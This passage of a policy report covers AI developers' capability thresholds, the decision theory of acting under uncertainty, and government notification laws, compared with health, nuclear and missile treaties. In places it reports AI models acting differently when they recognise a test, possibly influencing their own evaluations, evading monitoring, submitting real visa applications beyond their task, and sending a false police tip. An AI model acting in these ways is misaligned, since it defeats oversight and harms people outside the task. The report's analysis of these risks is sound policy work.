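Faults in the test equipment can have a similar effect. When Anthropic ran a public test of computer tasks on Opus 4.5, limits on computing resources disrupted up to 13% of results, mostly because programs ran out of memory. Staff reduced these errors to below 1% by raising the limits.

Other tests become too easy, as some of Google's did. Opus 4.6 solved almost every hacking challenge in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each. It scored 66% on CyberGym, another hacking test, with one attempt at each task. Anthropic said it could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track progress in cybersecurity. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym.

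Tests that remain difficult can contradict each other, and the conclusion then depends on which test staff trust most. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard software problems, just below the 22.5 that Anthropic had set as the mark for an early checkpoint. But it exceeded most of the marks for the more advanced AI research threshold. For example, it achieved a 34× speedup in training a small language model, where the mark was 4×. In biology, it did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of tests but was slightly less helpful in the trial with experts.

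Contamination, in which test questions or answers enter the training data, usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic gives an example from AIME, a mathematics competition. Opus 4.5's working led to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model gave the official answer, 237, which it had probably memorised. Anthropic had tried to remove such material from the training data, but its filters missed reworded questions and solutions. Contamination can cause false alarms, and it can also cause a missed crossing if staff wrongly dismiss a real improvement as memorisation.

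A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than it would elsewhere. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal signals of test awareness. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the company reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests imply, though the model may also use its suspicion of a test to spot misuse. The experiment measured willingness, not ability, so it does not show how much a model could hide by deliberately failing a capability test.

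Because staff were short of time, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic found no sign that the model had dangerous goals and considered the risk small. But if a later model did have such goals, it could use this kind of work to influence the evidence about itself.

Staff surveys avoid some of these problems because people judge the model on real work, but they have their own weaknesses. Of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6, three initially said that, given better tools, it could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said that it already could. Anthropic contacted all five because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this view. Each either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

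The follow-up was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, and a one-sided check can only move the result in one direction. The sample is small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, a result of zero would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of staff holding the opposite view. The respondents also work for the company whose release depended on the result.

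### How much doubt is enough

If staff cannot rule out a crossing, they need some way to decide how much doubt justifies action. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning the cost of acting when the model has not crossed. X is the cost of a miss, meaning the avoidable harm from failing to act when it has. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of waiting is p × X. Acting is better when:

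p × X > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as:

p > F / (F + X)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This means acting even when the model is 98% likely to be below the threshold.

The answer depends on the action, because a false alarm does much more harm with some actions than with others. The figures in this table are invented. One unnecessary round of tests does 1 unit of harm, and a miss is assumed always to do 1,000.

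| Action | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Run another round of tests | 1 | 0.1% |
| Notify one government in confidence | 10 | 1% |
| Add stronger safeguards | 20 | 2% |
| Pause development | 100 | 9% |
| Notify the public | 250 | 20% |

An unnecessary pause does more harm than an unnecessary test because it delays useful work and may let a less careful rival move ahead. The developer can end a pause but cannot undo a public notification once rivals have read it. A company might still consider the pause worse, while a government might disagree, so the order of the last two rows is debatable.

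The harm from a miss also varies. Skipping a test does less harm if another is due next month, and X should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If stronger safeguards would prevent only half of the harm assumed in the table, the 2% becomes nearly 4%. Nobody can measure F or X precisely for a catastrophe, but writing down even rough values makes it easier to see where people disagree. For example, two officials who both think there is a 5% chance of a crossing may disagree about a pause only because they have different views of how harmful a delay would be.

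The rule also explains why reassurance becomes harder to obtain as models improve. Suppose that a model below the threshold always gets a low score, and that a model past it has a 10% chance of getting one because of weak elicitation. If staff thought before the test that there was a 10% chance of a crossing, a low score reduces it to:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1%

This is below the 2% threshold for stronger safeguards, so staff can leave the existing ones in place. If a more capable model gets the same low score, but staff began with a 30% chance that the model was dangerous, the result is 4.1%, which calls for stronger safeguards but not a pause. Better elicitation would make the test useful again. If it reduced a dangerous model's chance of a low score to 1%, the 4.1% would fall to 0.4%.

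### Precaution and the meaning of a threshold

A developer that always acts when the probability of a crossing is 2% will usually be wrong. People may then stop taking its ratings seriously, and may no longer know whether "High" means the model has a dangerous ability or the developer isn't sure.

News reports have already blurred this distinction. Fortune (2025) wrote that the High rating for ChatGPT agent "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI had made the doubt clear in its announcement, which *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes. But the company has not always been so careful. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, chief executive Sam Altman called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026), while the company wrote in its blog post that there was no definitive evidence that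 the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

A precautionary rating can also mislead outsiders into seeing a sudden gain in capability when the change is small. In June 2025, OpenAI still rated its o3 model below High in biology, according to the technology site BGR. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High a month later, but *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the agent performed similarly to models like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities.

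The High rating in cybersecurity then spread quickly, starting with a specialised coding model in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model in March, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the rating to all three models in that family in July, including the fastest and cheapest. The rating may be right for each of them, but it no longer helps anyone tell them apart. People could become indifferent to a rating applied this widely, though this isn't evidence that anyone has started to ignore it.

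Defenders of precaution can answer that the rating exists to put safeguards in place before they are needed. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and called such precaution essential. Anthropic's experience supports that view. About 11 months after activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed a similar threshold. By then the company had used and improved the safeguards on several models.

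That is a strong argument for early safeguards, which work whether or not the public understands the rating, but a weaker one for public warnings, which work only if people respond. F includes the attention lost through repeated false alarms. This loss raises the probability needed to justify a public warning but hardly affects a decision to run another test.

Developers could avoid much of the confusion by reporting "crossed" and "not ruled out" as separate findings and setting a date to review any "not ruled out" finding. Anthropic came close to this with Opus 4 by calling ASL-3 a precaution and saying it might remove the protections later. But it set no deadline for deciding, and without one a provisional rating can become permanent by default.

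## When developers must tell a government under present laws and commitments

A developer that rates a model as dangerous, or cannot rule out that it is, does not automatically have to tell any government. Most present reporting duties are triggered by a training-compute threshold, a release or an incident. Officials can date and prove such events more easily than a gain in ability, but an incident may happen long after the gain, and the developer may never release the model.

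### The European Union's two-week notice

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal capability trigger. It places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" on the EU market, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these capabilities are hard to test for, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has them.

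The company must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The notice must contain the information needed to show that the condition is met. The company can include arguments against the classification, and the Commission can designate a model even if nobody has notified it.

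A developer may have to give notice before training begins. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute up front, so they can know in advance that a model will pass the threshold. The earlier hypothetical run, with 20,000 chips working for 90 days, would pass 10^25 FLOPs on about day 15 and end at about 6 × 10^25. The developer would know this when it reserved the chips, so its two-week deadline for notice could expire before training started. Capability tests can't provide a warning that early because they require a model to test.

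The drawback is that the Commission learns little from the notice about what the model will be able to do. Frontier models are now well past 10^25, so a modest improvement and an alarming one produce much the same notice. If reasoning or tools later improve a model that the Commission already knows about, the developer doesn't have to notify it again. The legal definition also moves with the most advanced models while the compute figure stays fixed, so the figure gradually covers models that are no longer near the frontier.

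The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, kept this duty. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which incorporates changes up to 27 July 2026, still includes it. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

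### Model Reports and incident deadlines

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can meet the extra duties. It is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

The Code's safety chapter works much like the developers' own frameworks. A company that signs the Code sorts risks into tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and allows for a safety margin. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points, which it may define by time, training compute or stage of development. It also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and it gives its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore learn of an expected crossing before it happens. But the developer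 makes the estimate itself, and the estimate may be months old by the time it turns out to be wrong.

The AI Office gets more detail from the Model Report, which, as the law firm BCLP explains, a developer must provide before placing a model on the market. The report describes the systemic risks the developer identified, how it analysed them and what it did to reduce them. This should reveal a dangerous capability to the regulator, but a developer that discovers one six months before launch can wait six months to report it.

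Serious incidents have their own deadlines. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the rest of the procedure. The developer has up to 15 days to report other incidents, depending on severity. It then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. The report must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the model's part in the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. The developer must also check sources such as media reports and research papers for incidents it might otherwise miss.

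### California's incident rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer of the hypothetical run above would have to notify the European Commission, but the run would fall outside the Californian law unless later training added another 4 × 10^25 operations.

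A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident);
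- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

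Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. The theft of a model's weights is not a reportable incident until someone is hurt, whereas the EU Code gives a developer five days to report a serious breach. The legislature seems to have wanted broader reporting, since it wrote in its findings that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Yet the emergence of a capability is not among the four kinds of incident. Large developers must also define capability thresholds in a published framework, but the law does not require them to tell the state when a model reaches one.

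The break-in at Hugging Face soon tested this definition. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider it reportable under SB 53. That is a natural reading, since the law mostly covers incidents that have already caused injury or very large losses. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

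SB 53 does cover unreleased models in another way. Every three months, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise for the state any assessments of the catastrophic risks that their own use of their models could create. The state accepts these summaries and the incident reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The summaries are the most useful part of the law for spotting a capability gain, because they are due even without a release or an accident. But a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, and has to summarise only the assessments it has made. A model that becomes dangerous just after one summary could also go unreported for three months.

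A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model. Foreign governments can read these summaries too, provided the developer publishes them in full. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

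In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) defend the law's general approach. They argue that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, and that disclosure produces the evidence for better ones. But they think California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that automates its own research.

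### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same list of incidents, but it requires developers to report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

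New York's deadline is also harder to delay than the one in Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time by postponing its conclusion, although a court might have to decide what its staff knew and when.

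New York and California treat summaries of internal risks differently. New York's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months, and it may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law lets officials forward incident reports to the federal government but does not mention forwarding these summaries. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to require notice of a capability crossing without a new statute. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law that also includes incident reporting.

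### How OpenAI fits its tiers to these laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework connects the company's own tiers to these duties. It has three tiers for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical threats. Tier 2 largely repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, and Tier 3 largely repeats its definition of Critical. Tier 1 covers weaker models, a level that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework as unnecessary.

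The law widens what OpenAI has to consider. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's summary leaves out. The legal document includes persuasion, which OpenAI had moved to other policies, as "harmful manipulation", but doesn't define tiers for it. It sets three tiers for loss of control, which are mostly exploratory. A model at Tier 2 can reliably evade detection, including by staff who monitor its written reasoning.

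OpenAI assigns these tiers much as it rates a model High or Critical. It decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier.

None of this involves reporting to a government. OpenAI's section on external reporting covers only incidents. Staff investigate a possible incident, check whether any law makes it reportable and, if so, inform the authorities by the deadline. If a model reaches Tier 3 without an incident, OpenAI includes it in the Model Report and the public system card when it launches the model. OpenAI's early notice to the White House about Astra was voluntary, and this framework would not have required it.

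The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It also applies "in some cases" to internal models, with respect to risks from a model circumventing oversight. An internal model that could help design a biological weapon but showed no sign of evading control might therefore fall outside the framework. Anthropic's 30-day rule has had a similar gap since July 2026.

OpenAI makes an American company legally responsible for compliance in California and an Irish company responsible for compliance in the EU. The same event can therefore lead to two reports with different deadlines, or to only one. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the Irish company would have five days to tell the AI Office, but the American company would not have to file an incident report with California.

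### Voluntary reporting in Washington

The United States once had a federal reporting rule based on compute. An executive order of October 2023 directed the government to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 closely resembles that rule, according to PPC Land (2026), but participation is voluntary. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) considered the voluntary window a workable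 start.

Officials can learn more from access to a model than from a written notice, because they can run their own tests. But the government has kept the detailed framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the White House to publish it. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell which capabilities make a model subject to the review or what officials must do if they find something alarming.

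Federal incident reporting developed quickly in October after a disclosure by Anthropic, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic said that a model it was testing, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process.

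Soon afterwards, three federal agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for such cases. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Developers can also report near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An attack in which an outsider tricks the model does not count, because the outsider is the main cause.

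This definition covers much of what SB 53 misses, since it requires neither injury nor a released model. However, it applies only to what a model has done, so it excludes a model that could break into a power grid but has never tried.

Even a strict deadline depends on someone noticing the event. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A 72-hour limit starting at discovery would have shortened only the few days between detection and notification. Hoefer also warns that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher, which gives companies a reason to write less.

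The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits the six companies that signed it on 29 September to monitoring capabilities, but the findings stay inside each company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: internal controls on capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

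Deadlines were set on 3 December. By the end of that month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors could eventually make capability ratings more credible, but the accord does not direct them to tell the government about a dangerous model.

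### Commitments across borders

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to assess whether a model had reached a threshold and how close it was. They also promised to publish how they did this and, "as appropriate", to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese company.

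The Seoul text is unusual in linking capability thresholds to what developers tell governments. But it is voluntary, sets no deadline and does not require developers to notify a government when a model reaches a threshold. Because it refers to home governments, an American company would inform the US government and a Chinese company would inform the Chinese government, and neither government would have to pass the information on.

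Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. They agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and have tested models together, but their founding statement does not oblige them to warn one another about a dangerous model.

China has reporting rules of its own, but a dangerous ability alone does not trigger them. Companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching public AI services that could influence public opinion. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours in most other cases. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance.

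### A dangerous model that nobody has misused

Suppose an American developer finds in early 2027 that an unreleased model can help experts design a dangerous new pathogen. Nobody has misused the model, and the company decides to keep it for its own research. The Commission might already have a compute notice if the company had planned to offer the model in Europe, but the notice would not mention biology. The company would not submit a Model Report, because it was not launching the model. California and New York would receive a confidential summary, perhaps three months later, if the company had assessed the danger as a risk of internal use. Federal officials would hear about it only if the company chose to tell them, and no other country would have a right to know.

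Lawmakers had some reason to start with incident reporting. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on how the company interprets its own tests, so a duty to report every crossing could tempt developers to test less or set their thresholds higher. Safeguards that start at a threshold create the same temptation, but developers have still triggered them without proof of danger. Regular summaries reduce the problem because they are due whatever the tests show, but a law would also have to require the assessments they summarize.

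The obstacle for other countries is that each law sends information to its own jurisdiction's authorities. California's list of bodies that may receive incident reports includes no foreign government. New York's law allows sharing with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments, but doesn't require it. The EU can demand information from foreign companies because they want to sell there. Even so, the Commission needed an agreement with Anthropic to get access to Mythos, and confirmed it on 1 June 2026, after the model's launch in April. A small country without a comparable market would probably find such access harder to get.

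| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the developer reports | Is reaching a capability threshold enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOPs | Two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the condition | In principle, but compute usually decides |
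| EU Code, Model Report (voluntary) | Placing a model on the EU market | Before launch | AI Office | Risks, analysis and safeguards | No |
| EU Code, incidents (voluntary) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Timeline, harm, causes and corrective action | No |
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Date, short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use | No |
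| California SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the assessment | No, but the summary may reveal it |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident; internal-use assessment | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk; every three months or as agreed | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Much the same as in California | No, but the summary may reveal it |
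| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | A planned release of an advanced model | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government and some infrastructure operators | Access to the model | Unknown, because the rules are confidential |
| US agencies' practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Control incident or near-miss | No legal deadline | NIST, the NSA and CISA | What the agent did, and why | No |
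| White House Accord (voluntary) | Results of internal checks and audits | None for reports | The company's own board committee | Whether controls work, and any problems found | No government report |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | None specified | None | Home government, "as appropriate" | Details too sensitive to publish | No |
| China's service and incident rules | Launch of certain public services; significant cybersecurity incident | Before launch; usually one to four hours | Chinese regulators | Security assessment and algorithm details; facts of the incident | No |

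## How existing treaties decide what must be notified

No current law requires a state to warn others that a developer on its territory has built a dangerous model. States have similar duties for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and missile launches, but the triggers differ considerably. The health rules combine a fixed list of diseases with four questions for assessing other events. The nuclear convention defines the danger in general terms, and the missile agreements cover a whole class of launches, including harmless ones.

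### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state. Phelan and Gostin (2025) recount in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* that the rules covered a list of six diseases in 1951 and that by 1981 only plague, cholera and yellow fever were left. SARS, a new respiratory disease that caused an epidemic in 2002 and 2003, was not on the list. In 2005 states rewrote the regulations to cover health hazards of every kind.

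The current text is in the World Health Organization's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). National officials assess events with a flowchart in Annex 2, which has three starting points:

- A state must always notify a case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype.
- For certain other diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions.
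- They must ask the same questions about any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause.

The questions are:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise, officials reassess when they know more.

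The list is an absolute trigger, since a single case of smallpox must be notified wherever it occurs. The second question is relative. According to the annex, an event may be unusual because its cause is unknown, because cases are more severe than expected, or because the disease is abnormal for the area, season or population. Cholera might therefore be routine in one country and unexpected in another that had eliminated it. An unusual event requires notification only if officials also answer yes to a question about its consequences. This partly solves the main problem with relative triggers, which is that they detect a change without showing whether it matters.

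The regulations require a state to notify events that "may" constitute an international emergency, but leave it to WHO's Director-General to decide whether there is one. A false alarm does limited harm because WHO generally may not pass a state's notice on to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that control measures are likely to fail.

### How consistently officials answer the questions

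In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the national offices responsible for notifying WHO whether a state should notify it of each of ten fictional events. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 of the 193 offices replied. For six events, 76% to 91% of them agreed that the state should notify WHO. For the other four, the majorities were only 54% to 60%.

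A panel of seven experts judged the same events. The typical office agreed with the panel on four of the five events it considered notifiable, but on only two of the four it considered not notifiable. Officials disagreed most often about the risk of international spread. They also disagreed about whether a local outbreak of bacteria resistant to every antibiotic was unusual. Haustein and colleagues remark that one could cynically call it expected, because resistance has been growing for years. Steady progress in AI raises the same difficulty, since forecasters may have predicted a dangerous gain.

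Many officials did not follow the flowchart strictly, and 64% of the offices at least once broke the rule that two yes answers require notification. Their judgement seems to have helped, because applying the rule strictly would have produced more false alarms without catching significantly more real cases. But officials who are free to overrule the flowchart may also do so for political reasons.

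Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the questions on 175 real events. An investigator applied them strictly, using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions would have flagged 44 of the 46 that were. They would also have flagged 80 of the other 129, so nearly two-thirds of notifications would have been unnecessary.

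| Question | How often the investigator's answer matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Serious effect | 50% |
| Unusual or unexpected | 58% |
| International spread | 81% |
| Travel or trade restrictions | 96% |

The question about unusual events, which lets the regulations adapt to new diseases, is therefore one of the two least reliable. Edelstein and colleagues still prefer false alarms to missed outbreaks, at least while states send few notices. The false-alarm rate is probably lower in practice, because officials would not put every minor event through the flowchart.

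Both studies tested decisions on paper. Haustein and colleagues note that, in practice, a WHO audit found the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". They suspect that the cause is obstacles inside countries, such as weak surveillance and political or economic interests. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, from 2019, supports this. Most of the 121 officials who replied knew how to notify WHO but had trouble getting cooperation from other ministries. Politicians may also have a formal say. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials seek approval from the health department before they notify WHO of a case on the fixed list.

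### Wuhan and the 2024 amendments

WHO learned of the first COVID-19 outbreak, in Wuhan, from journalists, scientists and health workers before China officially reported it. When China confirmed the outbreak, it described the virus as "SARS-like". According to Phelan and Gostin, this wrongly suggested that the virus did not spread easily between people. They think the delays and inaccuracies probably slowed the international response.

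Whatever China's own reasons were, any state in that position has an incentive to wait, because an early report can lead other countries to restrict travel and trade. The fourth question sharpens the conflict between this incentive and the duty to notify, because a state is more likely to be required to notify when it is more likely to suffer restrictions. The 24-hour limit doesn't prevent delay, because it begins only when officials have assessed the event, although the regulations call for states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

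In 2024 states amended the regulations, but they left the basic duty to notify unchanged. The main changes to the trigger and the steps around it were small:

- The fixed list now includes polio from vaccine-derived viruses as well as wild ones.
- Officials must use the four questions for clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.
- If officials lack the information to complete the assessment, the state "should" keep WHO informed, where the old text had "may".
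- If a state refuses WHO's offer to help assess a grave risk, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, where the old text again had "may".

Phelan and Gostin point out that a respiratory cluster would probably have required an assessment under the old text too, so clearer wording alone might not have brought an earlier notice from Wuhan. WHO's power to act on unofficial reports was more useful. WHO can ask a state to verify such a report, and the state must send a first reply and whatever information it has within 24 hours.

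States negotiating amendments to the International Health Regulations rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an international emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but eleven states, including the United States, had rejected them, most because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept silent about the accident, which protected its reputation and that of its reactors until workers at a Swedish nuclear power plant detected fallout. It acknowledged the accident on the evening of 28 April. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention on early notification.

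The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give notice of an accident that meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The accident must also have caused, or be capable of causing, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state must then notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", and promptly follow up with the information it has on matters such as the cause, the weather and the expected path of the release.

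The convention sets no radiation level and no deadline in hours, so a state can give notice before anyone has measured the release, and the same wording covers a damaged reactor and a falling satellite. Negotiators also didn't have to agree on a safe dose for every radioactive substance, which may be one reason they finished quickly. The convention took effect a month after its adoption and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

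The disadvantage is that the state with the accident decides whether it could affect its neighbours, and has an interest in deciding that it couldn't. The answer is obvious after a large release, but in a borderline case other states would find it hard to prove a breach. They can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the state opted out when it joined. The list also omits nuclear weapons. States "may" give notice of accidents outside the main duty, but don't have to.

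A numerical scale came later, in 1990, when experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to communicate how serious an event is for safety (IAEA, 2009). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*). The scale also covers near-misses, based on how far they weakened a plant's layers of protection.

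INES does not determine when a state must notify others. According to an IAEA leaflet, the scale doesn't replace existing reporting criteria and isn't part of formal emergency arrangements. The US regulator does not require plant operators to use it for notification. A rating often depends on facts that emerge slowly. Japanese officials first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 and did not raise it to level 7 until a month later. If neighbouring countries had been entitled to a warning only at level 7, it would have come far too late. A severity scale can help the public understand a notice, but the duty to notify has to begin before the severity is certain.

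### Missile launches

A test of a long-range missile can look like the start of a nuclear attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before such launches, to reduce the risk of war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, 1988). The United States and Russia still use the agreement, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) mentions similar ones between Russia and China and between India and Pakistan.

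The notification requirement applies to any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, so nobody has to judge whether a launch is dangerous. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. A notice stays valid for four days from the planned date, so a short postponement doesn't require a new one.

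The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended the idea to many more countries and to rockets that launch satellites. States that join notify each other before launches, giving the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The Code is only politically binding, and SIPRI, a peace research institute, notes that it has no mechanism for verifying what states declare. Kurs' *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches* reports that the United States and 40 other countries have urged all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches.

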